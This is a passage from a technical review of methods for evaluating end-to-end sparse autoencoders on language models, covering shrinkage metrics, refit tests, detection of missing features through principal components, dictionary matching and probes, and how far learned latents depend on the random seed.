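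Rajamanoharan and colleagues also point out that an SAE with γ = 1 and some remaining error must produce reconstructions that are shorter, on average, than the original activations. The mean squared length of the reconstructions equals that of the activations minus the mean squared error. If the squared error is 15% of the squared length, the reconstructions are about 0.92 times as long as the activations, even though γ = 1 indicates no shrinkage.

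On a one-layer language model, they found a γ of about 1 for Gated SAEs, which detect features and estimate their strength separately. For ordinary L1-trained SAEs, γ was below 1 and fell further as they raised the penalty. γ also depends on the model. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained reconstruction SAEs on two eight-layer models that predict moves in board games, and report a γ of about 0.98 for chess and about 0.80 for Othello. A γ of 0.8 in an end-to-end SAE is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from a reconstruction-trained SAE on the same layer of the same model. Karvonen and colleagues also found γ unstable when L0 was near zero, where the reconstruction is little more than the decoder bias.

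Position 0 is the most serious of three things that can make γ misleading. The L2 ratio counts every token equally, so one position in 1,024 barely moves it, but γ weights tokens by squared length. Suppose a sequence has one activation of length 3,000 and 1,023 of length 100, and the SAE shrinks them to 0.99 and 0.32 of their original length, as in the downstream variant at layer 10, without changing their direction. γ is then 0.81, although the SAE has removed about two thirds of the length of every token but one. Position 0 therefore has to be left out of the calculation. Braun and colleagues found smaller outliers in the same direction at the tokens that separate documents, so it is safer to exclude those too.

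The decoder bias can also hide shrinkage. Suppose the average activation has length 10, and a particular token adds 4 at right angles to it. If the SAE's bias matches the average exactly but its latents fire at half strength, it reconstructs (10, 4) as (10, 2). The L2 ratio is then 0.95 and the scale bias is 0.96. Subtracting the average original from each original, and the average reconstruction from each reconstruction, brings both metrics to the correct value of 0.5. Both averages are taken over tokens.

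The third problem is the choice of length. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* defines a "feature shrinkage ratio" as the L1 length of the reconstruction (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) divided by the L1 length of the original. Like the L2 ratio, it doesn't distinguish omitted features from shrunken ones. If each feature lies along one axis, the activation with strengths 12 and 5 gives a ratio of 12/17, or 0.71, even though the one active latent has exactly the right strength. The ratio needs the same kind of correction before it can be used to measure shrinkage.

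For an end-to-end TopK SAE with no reconstruction term, nothing pulls the length down, so γ may be above or below 1. A γ of 1.5 is as much a scale error as a γ of 0.67.

### Refitting the active latents

γ is one number for the whole SAE, whereas end-to-end training should shrink some features far more than others. To look at individual latents, use the refit test, which Gao and colleagues borrowed from older sparse coding methods such as k-SVD and the relaxed Lasso. It keeps the active latents and the decoder fixed and adjusts only the latents' values, without letting any go below zero, until the squared error is as low as possible.

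The refit raised activations in L1-trained SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. It lowered the squared error and the cross-entropy for both kinds, but closed only part of the gap between them.

In Bal's toy-model version, the L1 and TopK SAEs each had about four active latents. On 5,000 held-out activations, refitting removed 91.2% of the L1 SAE's squared error. It also removed 64.8% of the TopK SAE's, even though it left the average latent value unchanged. A large drop in error is therefore not evidence of shrinkage. A better test is whether refitting moves the latent values mostly in one direction.

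Refitting lowers the error even without shrinkage because the encoder is too simple to find the best activations for every token. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse combination of features, even when a better algorithm could. Suppose a layer stores 16 features in 8 dimensions, with up to three active at once. The encoder computes its 16 pre-activations from 8 numbers, so they can vary in only 8 independent ways, which is too few to recover every combination. Refitting avoids this limit because it solves a separate problem for each token.

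Refitting can also raise a latent's value because the SAE has no latent for another feature in the activation. Suppose a latent correctly has the value 5, and the activation also contains a feature of strength 3 that has no latent. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.6, the refit raises the latent from 5 to 6.8, an increase of 36%, because the larger value covers part of what is missing. This matters more for end-to-end SAEs with few active latents than for the SAEs that Gao and colleagues tested, because the end-to-end SAEs leave out a good deal of the activation. An increase by a similar factor in most latents points to shrinkage, whereas a mixture of rises and falls suggests that the latents are compensating for missing features.

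For an end-to-end SAE, squared error was never the objective, so a refit against it answers only half the question. The other half needs a second refit, with the same latents active and the decoder still fixed, that minimises the KL divergence between the altered model's output and the original's. Comparing the results helps to separate the causes:

| Refit against squared error | Refit against KL | Likely cause |
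|---|---|---|
| Values rise | Values rise | The L1 penalty held them below what the output needs |
| Values rise | Values stay | The later layers are insensitive to the missing length |
| Values fall to near zero | Values stay | Substitution: the latent helps the output but matches nothing in the activation |
| Values stay | Values stay | Little shrinkage; any remaining error comes from omission or wrong directions |

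The substitution row follows from the French example, where the SAE wrote along a direction perpendicular to the model's own. Setting that latent to zero minimizes squared error, but KL is lowest when the latent keeps its current value.

Every step of the KL refit requires a forward and a backward pass through the remaining layers. The refit also has many free values, more than 28,000 for a single 1,024-token sequence with 28 active latents per token. The optimiser can adjust these values to match the output in ways that have nothing to do with shrinkage. A safer version fits one multiplier per latent, like Wright and Sharkey's scaling factors, on one set of texts and measures the KL on another.

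Another version of the test takes much less compute. It scales the whole reconstruction by a single multiplier, which increases in steps from 1 to 1/γ, and records the KL at each step. If the KL falls, the lost length was making the later layers' output worse. If it stays flat, the lost length did not affect the output, as should be the case for an SAE placed after the last layer. If it rises, either the later layers have come to depend on the shorter vectors or the larger multiplier is amplifying latents that should not be active. No published study appears to have run either version on an end-to-end SAE, so it is not known how much of the shrinkage in the GPT-2 SAEs falls into each row of the table.

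### How much error remains after normalising

Later layers read the residual stream after layer normalisation, so it makes sense to compare activations in that form too. Braun and colleagues compared the activations of the original model with those of the model with an SAE inserted before layer 6, both at layer 6 and at later layers. They computed the explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the original activations that the altered ones reproduce. They did this for the raw activations and again after subtracting from each vector the mean of its entries and scaling the result to length one.

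Normalising greatly improved the explained variance of the end-to-end SAEs, so length accounts for a large part of their raw error. But the overall pattern stayed the same and the curves kept similar shapes, so a large error in direction remains after the correction. Cosine similarities measured on 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens support this. Both end-to-end variants reproduced the direction of the activations at their own layer markedly worse than the reconstruction-trained SAEs, though some of that difference again comes from sparsity.

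A higher L2 ratio does not guarantee a more faithful reconstruction, even between two SAEs at the same layer. At layer 10, Braun and colleagues found that the SAE with downstream reconstruction kept about twice as much of the activations' length as the plain end-to-end SAE (0.32 against 0.15) but reproduced their direction less well. At layer 6, it did better on both length and direction.

The improvement from normalising probably overstates the effect of shrinkage on ordinary tokens, again because of position 0. At layer 6, the end-to-end SAE shrinks a position 0 activation of length 3,000 to 0.11 of its length, a shortfall of 2,670. If the other 1,023 activations are 100 long and the SAE shrinks them to 0.31 of their length, each falls short by 69. Position 0 then contributes almost 60% of the total squared shortfall. After normalisation it counts no more than any other token. Braun and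 colleagues do not mention leaving it out of this analysis, so part of the gain may come from one token per sequence.

Subtracting the mean of the entries also removes a component that an end-to-end SAE can reconstruct wrongly without penalty, because it doesn't affect the later layers. Subtracting that mean from both vectors in every comparison and changing only the scaling isolates the effect of length.

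Scaling both vectors to length one exaggerates the error that remains. The squared error between the scaled vectors is 2 − 2c, where c is their cosine similarity, whereas the best possible rescaling of the reconstruction would leave 1 − c². At a cosine of 0.8 the exaggeration is slight, with errors of 0.40 and 0.36. It vanishes as the cosine approaches 1 but grows quickly as the cosine falls, and at 0.3 the errors are 1.40 and 0.91.

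### Models newer than GPT-2

There appear to be no published L2 ratios for end-to-end SAEs on any model newer than GPT-2. Researchers have trained end-to-end SAEs on newer models but reported other measurements. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* describes TopK SAEs with 64 active latents, trained on KL alone at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 2 billion tokens and layer 12 of Llama-3.2-1B for 4 billion. It compares cross-entropy against training time. Karvonen also compared cross-entropy, on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, and added a set of interpretability benchmarks.

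The GPT-2 figures are a poor guide to the SAEs trained on KL alone, because those SAEs have no L1 penalty to shrink their reconstructions. The error in scale should be larger for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, than for Gemma-2-2B, which has 26, because fewer layers remain after layer 12 to constrain the length of the reconstructions.

The SAEs that Karvonen calls end-to-end should have a γ much closer to 1, at least with TopK, because he kept the squared error in the loss throughout training. Computing γ for such an SAE, with position 0 left out, takes one pass over a few hundred sequences.

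## Finding which features are missing

Multiplying a reconstruction by 1/γ corrects its overall length. The remaining error in direction could come from one large missing feature or from hundreds of small ones, and the cosine does not show which. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so researchers check SAEs against a substitute: the principal components of the activations, the latents of a second SAE, or labels that a simple classifier can predict from the activations. A feature that the substitute doesn't cover can go missing without anyone noticing.

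### Comparing directions

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the previous ones, up to 768 directions for GPT-2 small. For each of these components, researchers can measure how far each activation extends along it before and after the SAE, then correlate the two sets of values over many tokens. A correlation near 1 means that the SAE tracks the component. Uniform shrinkage, such as halving every value, doesn't lower the correlation, so a low correlation suggests that the SAE is omitting the component.

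A low correlation does not tell you whether the model uses the component. Resample ablation does, and it runs on the original model with no SAE inserted. It replaces the part of an activation that lies along the component by the same part of an activation from another text:

a(x) ← a(x) − P a(x) + P a(x′)

Here x is the text, x′ is a different text, and P is the projection that keeps only the part along the chosen direction. The rest of the activation is unchanged. If the output distribution hardly changes, the model does not depend on the exact value of the component. Setting the component to zero would be a cruder test, because the model may never produce a zero there. If a component is always close to 50, swapping 50 for 51 would hardly change the output, but deleting the component could wreck it. An SAE still needs no latent for such a component, because its decoder bias can supply the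 constant.

Braun and colleagues applied both tests at layer 10. They had first used UMAP, which places similar directions near each other on a plane, to map the decoder directions of a reconstruction-trained SAE and an end-to-end SAE with downstream reconstruction. One region of the map held 593 latents from the reconstruction-trained SAE and only 2 from the end-to-end SAE. These 593 latents point partly away from the first principal component.

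That component is almost exactly the direction of the huge activations at position 0. The end-to-end SAE preserved it almost perfectly there, with a correlation of 0.996, but the correlation at all other positions was 0.262, so the reconstruction accounts for only about 7% of the component's variance at those positions. The reconstruction-trained SAE preserved it well everywhere, and the end-to-end SAE did much better on the other components.

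Resample-ablating the component in GPT-2 small at every position after the first changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01. Of the first 30 components, each ablated the same way, this one had the least effect on the output even though it had the most variance.

For this reason, Braun and colleagues consider the omission an improvement. The end-to-end SAE did not have to represent a component merely because it is large, and they suggest that this gave it a cleaner dictionary, without the cluster of latents that point partly away from one direction. The improvement is modest, since 593 latents are less than 2% of the roughly 33,000 live latents in the reconstruction-trained SAE.

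The ablation justifies dropping the component, but it is weaker evidence about the 593 latents. A latent that points partly away from the first component also points partly in other directions, which the ablation did not remove. The end-to-end SAE may have kept the content in those directions in latents that lack the first component, which UMAP would have placed in a different region, or it may have lost that content. Counting the latents in one region doesn't show which happened.

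Evidence from other SAEs is mixed on whether losing the 593 latents matters. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on reconstruction and found that they rebuild the first component from dozens of latents that each point partly along it. The other parts of these latents cancel, so the latents are by-products of how the SAE rebuilds one direction. If the 593 latents are of this kind, losing them doesn't matter. But the layer-10 SAEs had an L1 penalty, and when Delisle and Tan added a strong one to their GPT-2 SAEs, the number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to 1,307 per SAE. These latents also recurred much more often across training runs, which suggests that they represent real features. Settling this for the layer-10 SAEs would require resample-ablating the rest of each latent's direction too.

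Principal components are also a poor substitute for a list of features. Delisle and Tan found that the first component accounts for 97% of the variance in the middle of GPT-2, because of a few outlier activations. Leaving out position 0 fixes this in some models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, where the share falls from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it remains at 99.7%.

Losing a rare feature barely lowers the correlations. Suppose a feature lies along a component whose other variation has a standard deviation of 10, and the feature appears with strength 5 on one token in a thousand. If the SAE reproduces everything except this feature, the correlation is still 0.9999. Most features will be spread over many components, so losing one lowers many correlations by a tiny amount each.

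Sorting directions by their effect on the model instead of by variance avoids part of this problem. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) compute how a small change in an activation alters the final-layer activations, averaged over 1,000 prompts. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they split the 2,304 dimensions into 1,536 "live" directions with larger average effects and 768 "quiet" ones. Correlating the live directions before and after the SAE would show losses that are likely to matter. They warn that a quiet direction may still matter in some contexts. One reason is that their average keeps the sign of each effect. If a direction pushes the final activation one way in half of contexts and equally far the other way in the rest, its average effect is zero. The output sensitivity g averages squared effects, which cannot cancel.

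Ablating one direction at a time can also miss redundant features. If two directions carry the same information and the later layers can use either, ablating one changes little, but an SAE that drops both loses information the model depends on. It is safer to ablate all the badly preserved directions together as well as separately.

### Comparing dictionaries

One way to find missing features is to compare the end-to-end SAE with a reconstruction-trained SAE on the same layer. Latents in the reconstruction-trained SAE that have no counterpart in the end-to-end SAE are candidates for missing features.

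Counterpart latents may have similar decoder directions, so they contribute similar directions to the reconstruction, or similar encoder directions, so they respond to similar inputs. They may also fire on the same tokens. A simple measure of this is the Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. It ignores how strongly they fire, so shrinkage doesn't affect it unless it pushes activations all the way to zero.

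These measures can disagree completely. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or perpendicular decoder directions and always fire in proportion, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. They also define a causal similarity, which compares how the output changes when each latent is removed. If the later layers behave like a fixed linear map, causal similarity equals the similarity of the latents' activations multiplied by the cosine between their decoder directions after the map. Two perpendicular latents can therefore have identical effects. This is the case for the SAE that replaces the French feature with a push towards "le", where comparing decoder directions would reveal the replacement but comparing outputs or firing tokens would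 not.

Combining decoder direction with firing tokens therefore says more than either alone:

| Decoder directions | Firing tokens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | The end-to-end SAE kept the feature |
| Different | Similar | Substitution: the latent detects the same thing but writes something else |
| Similar | Different | One SAE splits the feature more finely, or detects it less reliably |
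| Different | Different | Omission, or content spread over several latents |

Comparing encoder directions takes less compute than comparing firing tokens because it requires no text, but the results are harder to interpret. An encoder row also has to screen out interference from other features, so two latents for the same feature can have different rows if the dictionaries around them differ. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated between two reconstruction-trained SAEs on Pythia-160M. The paper counts a latent as shared only if it has the same counterpart under both encoder and decoder similarity, with a cosine of at least 0.7 on each. A substituted feature's latent would fail this rule and be counted as unmatched.

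The result also depends on which dictionary supplies the latents and which one is searched. Suppose a reconstruction-trained SAE has six latents: four nearly parallel ones for "by" in different contexts, one for French and one for recipes. An end-to-end SAE has two, one for "by" and one for French. If we search the reconstruction-trained SAE for matches to the end-to-end latents, both have a close match and nothing appears to be missing. If we search in the other direction, five of the six latents have a match, because all four "by" latents match the same one, and only the recipe latent is unmatched. If each latent can be used only once, there are only two pairs, and four of the six latents are unmatched.

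When matching latents from a reconstruction-trained SAE to those of an end-to-end SAE, letting several latents share a partner is suitable for checking whether the end-to-end SAE represents a direction at all, while one-to-one matching is better for checking whether it keeps finer distinctions. Paulo and Belrose criticise the shared-partner approach because many latents can end up with the same counterpart. They use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The choice made little difference for their two SAEs, which had the same number of latents. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, however, the reconstruction-trained SAE had about 26,000 alive latents and the end-to-end SAE with downstream reconstruction had about 15,000, so a one-to-one matching would leave at least 11,000 latents without a partner regardless of what they represent.

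For each end-to-end latent, Braun and colleagues found the most similar decoder direction in the reconstruction-trained SAE. At layer 6, latents trained without downstream terms had low similarity to their best match on average, and some resembled nothing in the other dictionary. With downstream terms, most latents had a closer match, but a separate group still had none. These results are evidence about substitution and about features that only the end-to-end SAE found. They cannot reveal omitted features, because the search starts from end-to-end latents and an omitted feature has none.

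Suvorikova and colleagues let each latent divide its match among several partners, so they don't have to choose a direction. A latent's weight is its share of its dictionary's total average squared activation, and an algorithm assigns one dictionary's weight to the other so that the total mismatch in activations is as small as possible. In two SAEs trained on a tiny language model, one latent in each fired mostly on "mom", "dad" and "my". The algorithm assigned 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. The second latent therefore covers nearly everything the first does and much more.

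Unmatched latents need a baseline, because reconstruction-trained SAEs that differ only in their random seed don't match completely either. On larger models, Suvorikova and colleagues found that the weakest latents, which together had about 10% of the squared activation, accounted for 28–40% of the mismatch between such SAEs. A missing counterpart is therefore the weakest evidence about end-to-end training when the latent has little activation. Such latents are not necessarily noise, though. Paulo and Belrose found unmatched latents with clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

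Inserting an unmatched latent into the other SAE directly tests whether it adds information. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call this stitching. They added latents from a larger SAE on GPT-2 small to a smaller one, one at a time, and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rose, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which was now counted twice. Latents whose highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 mostly lowered the error, and more similar ones mostly raised it. They chose a threshold of 0.4 for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, so a cosine cut-off from one model does not necessarily transfer to another.

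An end-to-end SAE should be rescaled before latents from another SAE are stitched into it, because shrinkage can make a duplicate look new. Suppose a feature has strength 5, and the end-to-end SAE has a latent for it that fires at 2. Adding a second latent for the same feature, which fires at 5, brings the total to 7 and reduces the squared error from 9 to 4. If the end-to-end SAE is first rescaled so that its latent fires at 5, the duplicate brings the total to 10 and the error rises from 0 to 25, as it should for a duplicate. A fall in squared error then means that the SAE had left out something in the activations. Recording the KL divergence of the output before and after each insertion is also useful, because a fall in KL means that the output depends on what was left out.

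These comparisons cannot detect a feature that is missing from both SAEs. Leask and colleagues found latents with new information every time they moved to a larger SAE, from 768 latents up to 12,288, so a reconstruction-trained SAE also misses features.

The most detailed published comparison is at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, where Braun and colleagues examined seven regions of a UMAP plot by hand:

| What the latents in the region respond to | Reconstruction-trained | End-to-end with downstream reconstruction |
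|---|---|---|
| Late positions in the text | 91 | 18 |
| End-of-text tokens and some line breaks | 2 | 48 |
| "by" and "from" | 31 | 20 |
| "at" | 19 | 11 |
| Places where a new sentence or idea begins | 67 | 3 |
| A second group similar to the previous one | 8 | 19 |
| Assorted specific words and phrases | 71 | 41 |

The end-to-end SAE had 58 alive latents for every 100 in the other SAE, so equal coverage would give the same ratio in each row. The rows for "at" and for assorted words match this ratio almost exactly, and the row for "by" and "from" comes close. These differences reflect dictionary size more than coverage.

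In those rows, the end-to-end latents are less specific than the reconstruction-trained ones. The reconstruction-trained SAE had separate latents for "goes by", "killed by", "step-by-step" and "Posted by", while each end-to-end latent responded to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. The end-to-end SAE still has latents for "by", but a reader cannot tell these uses apart unless other latents show the difference.

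The positional latents are a better candidate for omission, since the end-to-end SAE has 18 and a proportional number would be about 52. Braun and colleagues caution that it may have positional latents elsewhere on the map. For sentence openings, including the similar group in the next row, the end-to-end SAE has 22 latents and the comparison SAE has 75, so the end-to-end SAE has about half the proportional number. Without that group, the counts are 3 and 67.

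Even so, this loss would be surprising if it is real. These latents seem to raise the probability of words such as "Moreover" or "Afterwards", depending on whether the text is, for example, technical or a recipe. Latents that act so directly on the output should survive end-to-end training. Perhaps the end-to-end SAE does the same job with fewer, broader latents. Braun and colleagues reported no ablations for this region, so there is no evidence that the difference is harmless, unlike for the first component at layer 10.

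For end-of-text tokens, the end-to-end SAE has 48 latents and the other SAE has 2. Later tokens may use these markers to tell where their own document begins, which would affect many predictions. End-to-end training thus adds detail in some places and removes it in others. The seven regions cover only about 1% of each dictionary, and most were chosen because they looked different, so the table doesn't show how much the two SAEs differ overall.

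### Comparing what can be read out

Both previous methods compare directions, but a user often wants to know whether the SAE preserved a particular piece of information. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label, such as whether the text is French, from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. If a probe trained on the reconstructions is much less accurate on new text than one trained on the original activations, the SAE has lost information about the label.

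Two SAEs with the same reconstruction error and sparsity can lead a linear probe to different predictions. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves this with an example of two tokens whose activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs the first as (1.5, 0) and the second exactly. The other reconstructs the first exactly and the second as (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and one active latent per token. Suppose a ridge probe, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, is fitted to a target that is 1 on the first token and 0 on the second. At the penalty used in the example, it predicts 0.5 for the first token from the original activations, 0.69 from the first SAE's reconstructions, and 0.5 from the second's. If the target is instead 1 on the second token and 0 on the first, the probe's prediction for the second token is 0.5 from the first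 SAE and 0.69 from the second.

Omitting a weak direction can also harm probes almost as much as omitting a strong one, even when it adds far less squared error. Take two directions whose squared strengths, summed over a batch of tokens, are 100 and 4. Omitting the first adds 25 times as much squared error as omitting the second. But Deshpande's formula for the harm to probes, with a ridge penalty of 1 in the same units, gives 0.98 and 0.64, because extra strength hardly matters once a direction is strong enough for a probe to read.

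Deshpande trained SAEs with an extra loss term that penalises differences between the predictions of probes fitted to the original activations and of probes fitted to the reconstructions. The probes' targets are random, so the method needs no labels. The measure of these differences is called decoder distortion, where "decoder" means the probe, not the SAE's own decoder. On GPT-2 small after block 8, three SAEs trained this way had 10.6–11.4% less distortion than three otherwise identical SAEs trained on squared error alone. Their squared error was the same or slightly lower, so ordinary training had lost information that probes can read and that it could have kept without raising squared error. The new SAEs preserved 67–69% of random targets clearly better than the ordinary ones did, and 9–10% clearly worse.

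When Deshpande inserted the SAEs into GPT-2 small, the output KL on ordinary web text was also 0.9–2.6% lower with the new ones. But they did worse on an indirect-object task, where the model must complete a prompt such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". The unmodified model got 99.66% of 2,048 such prompts right. In all three pairs, accuracy was 0.88–2.39 percentage points lower with the new SAE than with the ordinary one. SAEs can therefore make more information readable and keep the output closer to the original on average, yet preserve a particular behaviour less well. None of these SAEs was trained end to end, but the lesson applies even more strongly to end-to-end SAEs, because their training minimises average output divergence.

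A probe can also give the wrong answer in either direction. It can succeed even though the feature is gone. In the French example, a probe trained on the reconstructions will learn to recognise French from the push towards "le". A successful probe therefore shows that the information survived, but not that it survived in the form the model used. Deshpande proves a general version of this. If the reconstructions are a rotated copy of the activations, refitted probes work exactly as well as before, but the later layers, whose weights stay fixed, would receive quite different inputs.

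The probe trained on the original activations can also be applied to the reconstructions without retraining. If it fails where a retrained probe works, the information has moved to another direction. Shrinkage can make the original probe fail too, so the reconstructions need to be rescaled first. Rescaling also makes the retrained probe a fairer test. If reconstructions have 0.15 of their original length, a probe needs weights almost seven times as large to make the same predictions, and a penalty on large weights will make those weights harder to learn.

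Finally, a reconstruction can contain a concept that is spread over dozens of latents, none of which a reader would recognise, so probing the latents can give a different result from probing the reconstruction. In one pair of SAEs on Pythia-160M, Deshpande tested probes limited to five latents on 60 families of concepts. The probes did slightly worse with the SAE that had been trained to preserve readable information.

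Probes are limited mainly by their need for labels. They can confirm the loss of a feature that someone thought to test for, but they can't find losses nobody expected. Deshpande's random targets don't need labels, but they have no meaning, so users can't tell from a badly preserved one what is missing.

### Harmless and harmful omissions

All three comparisons produce candidates, and resample ablation can sort them. The first step is to find each candidate's direction in the original activations. A principal component is already a direction, and an unmatched latent's direction is its decoder column. For a label, the difference between the average activations with and without it is a reasonable choice. The second step is to ablate that direction in the original model, without the SAE.

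If the output hardly changes, the omission is harmless for explanations of the model's output, but it may still matter for claims about what the model represents. For example, the absence of a latent for the author's gender in an end-to-end SAE is no evidence that the model has not inferred it, because the model may represent gender on texts where it doesn't affect its prediction of the next word.

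If the output does change, the omission is harmful. The SAE may have left part of the model's behaviour unexplained, in which case its own KL should be high on the same tokens. Otherwise, it has reproduced the behaviour by other means, which is substitution.

This rule can miss large effects on rare tokens, because researchers usually judge whether the output "hardly" changes by averaging the change over tokens. Suppose ablating a direction changes the output by 2 nats on one token in 10,000 and has no effect elsewhere. If the original model was certain of the next token, a change of 2 nats corresponds to a drop in that token's probability to about 14%. Yet the ablation adds only 0.0002 to the mean KL, a fiftieth of the 0.01 that counted as negligible at layer 10.

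The layer-10 average of 0.01 is ambiguous in the same way. Every token could have changed by about 0.01 nats, or one token in 200 could have changed by 2 nats and the rest not at all. End-of-text tokens are worth checking, since the first component has unusual values there too. If one token in 1,000 marks the end of a text, a change of 2 nats at every such token would add only 0.002 to the average.

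End-to-end training is also most likely to drop features of this kind, because their average sensitivity is so low. Losing them barely raises the mean KL.

A better test averages only over tokens where the feature is present. If the feature in the example is present on 1% of tokens, this raises the measured effect from 0.0002 to 0.02. Examining the largest changes individually, along with the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, also helps. This takes more text than most evaluations use, because 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens would contain only about ten of the relevant tokens, too few to affect even the 99.9th percentile. If the model uses a feature only in a kind of text that the evaluation corpus lacks, more tokens from the same corpus won't help. Anyone relying on the SAE for a particular behaviour therefore has to ablate the missing directions on prompts that elicit it.

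## Checking that the model still computes the same way

Even when an SAE leaves the model's predictions intact, the layers after it may compute them differently. If so, anyone who traces how one latent affects another through those layers would describe a computation that the original model does not perform.

### Error at each later layer

The most direct check is to run the same text through the model twice, once unmodified and once with the reconstruction inserted, and compare the residual streams before each later layer. If the streams match at every token before a given layer, the computation from that layer on must match too, since the weights are the same.

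Braun and colleagues computed the mean squared difference between the streams for the SAEs they inserted before layer 6. The end-to-end SAE and the reconstruction-trained SAE damaged the model's predictions almost equally, but the end-to-end SAE had a much larger error at every later layer. The SAE with downstream reconstruction had a larger error than the reconstruction-trained one at layer 6 but nearly the same error in the later layers, and it used about half as many active latents per token (37 against 69). The SAEs before layers 2 and 10 followed the same pattern. Reduced vector length explains part of the end-to-end SAE's error, but normalising the streams did not change the ranking.

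The size of the error at a later layer is hard to interpret by itself, because the residual stream carries the SAE's own error forward. Write a for the stream before a layer and w for what the layer adds to it, with a hat for the run that includes the SAE. After the layer, the error is

(â − a) + (ŵ − w)

Only the ŵ − w part of the error comes from the layer computing something different. Suppose an activation has length 100, and the SAE reconstructs it in the right direction but at half the length. Layer normalisation gives the next layer the same input as before, so ŵ = w, and the error of length 50 passes through unchanged. The squared error is therefore 2,500 even though the layer has computed the same thing. Comparing w with ŵ at each layer avoids this problem, as does comparing attention patterns, the weights with which each token draws on earlier ones.

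For the SAE with downstream reconstruction, a small later-layer error is also weaker evidence than it looks, because training directly minimises that error. It is stronger evidence at layer 10, where the downstream terms had little weight. A test outside the training loss would be more convincing, such as disabling the same attention head in the original model and in the model with the SAE, then comparing how much the predictions change. If the later layers compute the same way in both, disabling the head should change the predictions by about the same amount on the same tokens.

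### Training the SAE twice

Another check is whether two SAEs trained in the same way learn the same latents, as they should if the model determines which latents an SAE learns. Braun and colleagues tested this at layer 6 by training two SAEs of each kind with different seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the choice of training text. For each latent, they took the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the other SAE.

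Only the purely end-to-end pair learned clearly different directions. But at layers 2, 6 and 10, and for a range of sparsity penalties, runs of every kind with different seeds reached about the same L0 and cross-entropy increase, so a user could not have told from those scores that the latents had changed.

For random directions, the chance baseline in this test is a cosine similarity of about 0.15. That is the best match a random direction gets among 22,000 others in 768 dimensions, about as many as the end-to-end dictionary has. Real activations are not spread evenly over all dimensions, so the true baseline is probably somewhat higher.

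Two runs with different decoder directions could still have latents that fire on the same tokens. Someone who interprets latents by reading the texts that activate them would then reach the same conclusions from either run. An informal replication later tested this on pairs of SAEs from the original experiments. It largely reproduced the decoder result, then measured the Jaccard similarity between the sets of tokens on which latents from the two runs fire. It excluded latents that fired fewer than ten times, since two latents that each fire on only a few tokens can match completely by chance. The overlap was much lower for the end-to-end pair.

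The disagreement therefore affects the features that people interpret. Two end-to-end SAEs sort the same text into different categories, so a statement such as "the model represents French here" may depend on which SAE the researcher trained.

Both SAEs could still be right if each had learned a different sample from a larger set of real features. Most latents should then have either a nearly exact counterpart in the other run or none. If instead the loss does not determine the directions, many latents should have a counterpart that is only moderately similar. Training more SAEs also helps distinguish these cases, because if the set of features is finite, a growing share of each new run's latents should already have appeared in earlier runs.

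### Seed dependence in other SAEs

Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of latents recurred between runs on Llama-3-8B, even for reconstruction-trained SAEs. They also found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more between runs than TopK SAEs of similar sparsity. Braun and colleagues compared only SAEs with an L1 penalty, so the good agreement between their reconstruction-trained SAEs may not carry over to the TopK SAEs that are now common.

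Delisle and Tan found that the latents that matter most can be the least reproducible. They trained TopK SAEs from several seeds and ranked each SAE's latents by how much the model's cross-entropy rose when they set the latent to zero. They counted a latent as matched if another run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of a random 50.

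They trace this to the first principal component, which TopK SAEs rebuild from many latents that each point partly along it. Suppose the component has length 100. One latent pointing exactly along it would fire at 100. Two latents at 60 degrees to it, on opposite sides, could also each fire at 100. Each would contribute 50 along the component, and their sideways parts would cancel, giving the same reconstruction. A TopK loss doesn't favor either solution, so which one the SAE learns depends on the random seed. Setting one of the two latents to zero leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which makes both look important. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top-ranked latent and reproduced 88–100% of the damage.

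An L1 penalty breaks the tie in favor of the single latent, because the penalty is 100 for that latent and 200 for the two latents in the example. For TopK SAEs on GPT-2, adding this penalty on the reconstruction coefficients, the values that multiply the decoder directions, raised agreement among the top 50 latents from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. For Gated SAEs, whose usual sparsity penalty does not act on the magnitudes directly, agreement rose from 11% to 98%. L0 rose slightly, from 56.8 to 59.9, and the error outside the first component fell.

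Agreement also differed between types of SAE trained in the usual way. These are the percentages of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run:

| Model | Variance along the first component | TopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 5.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 100.0 |
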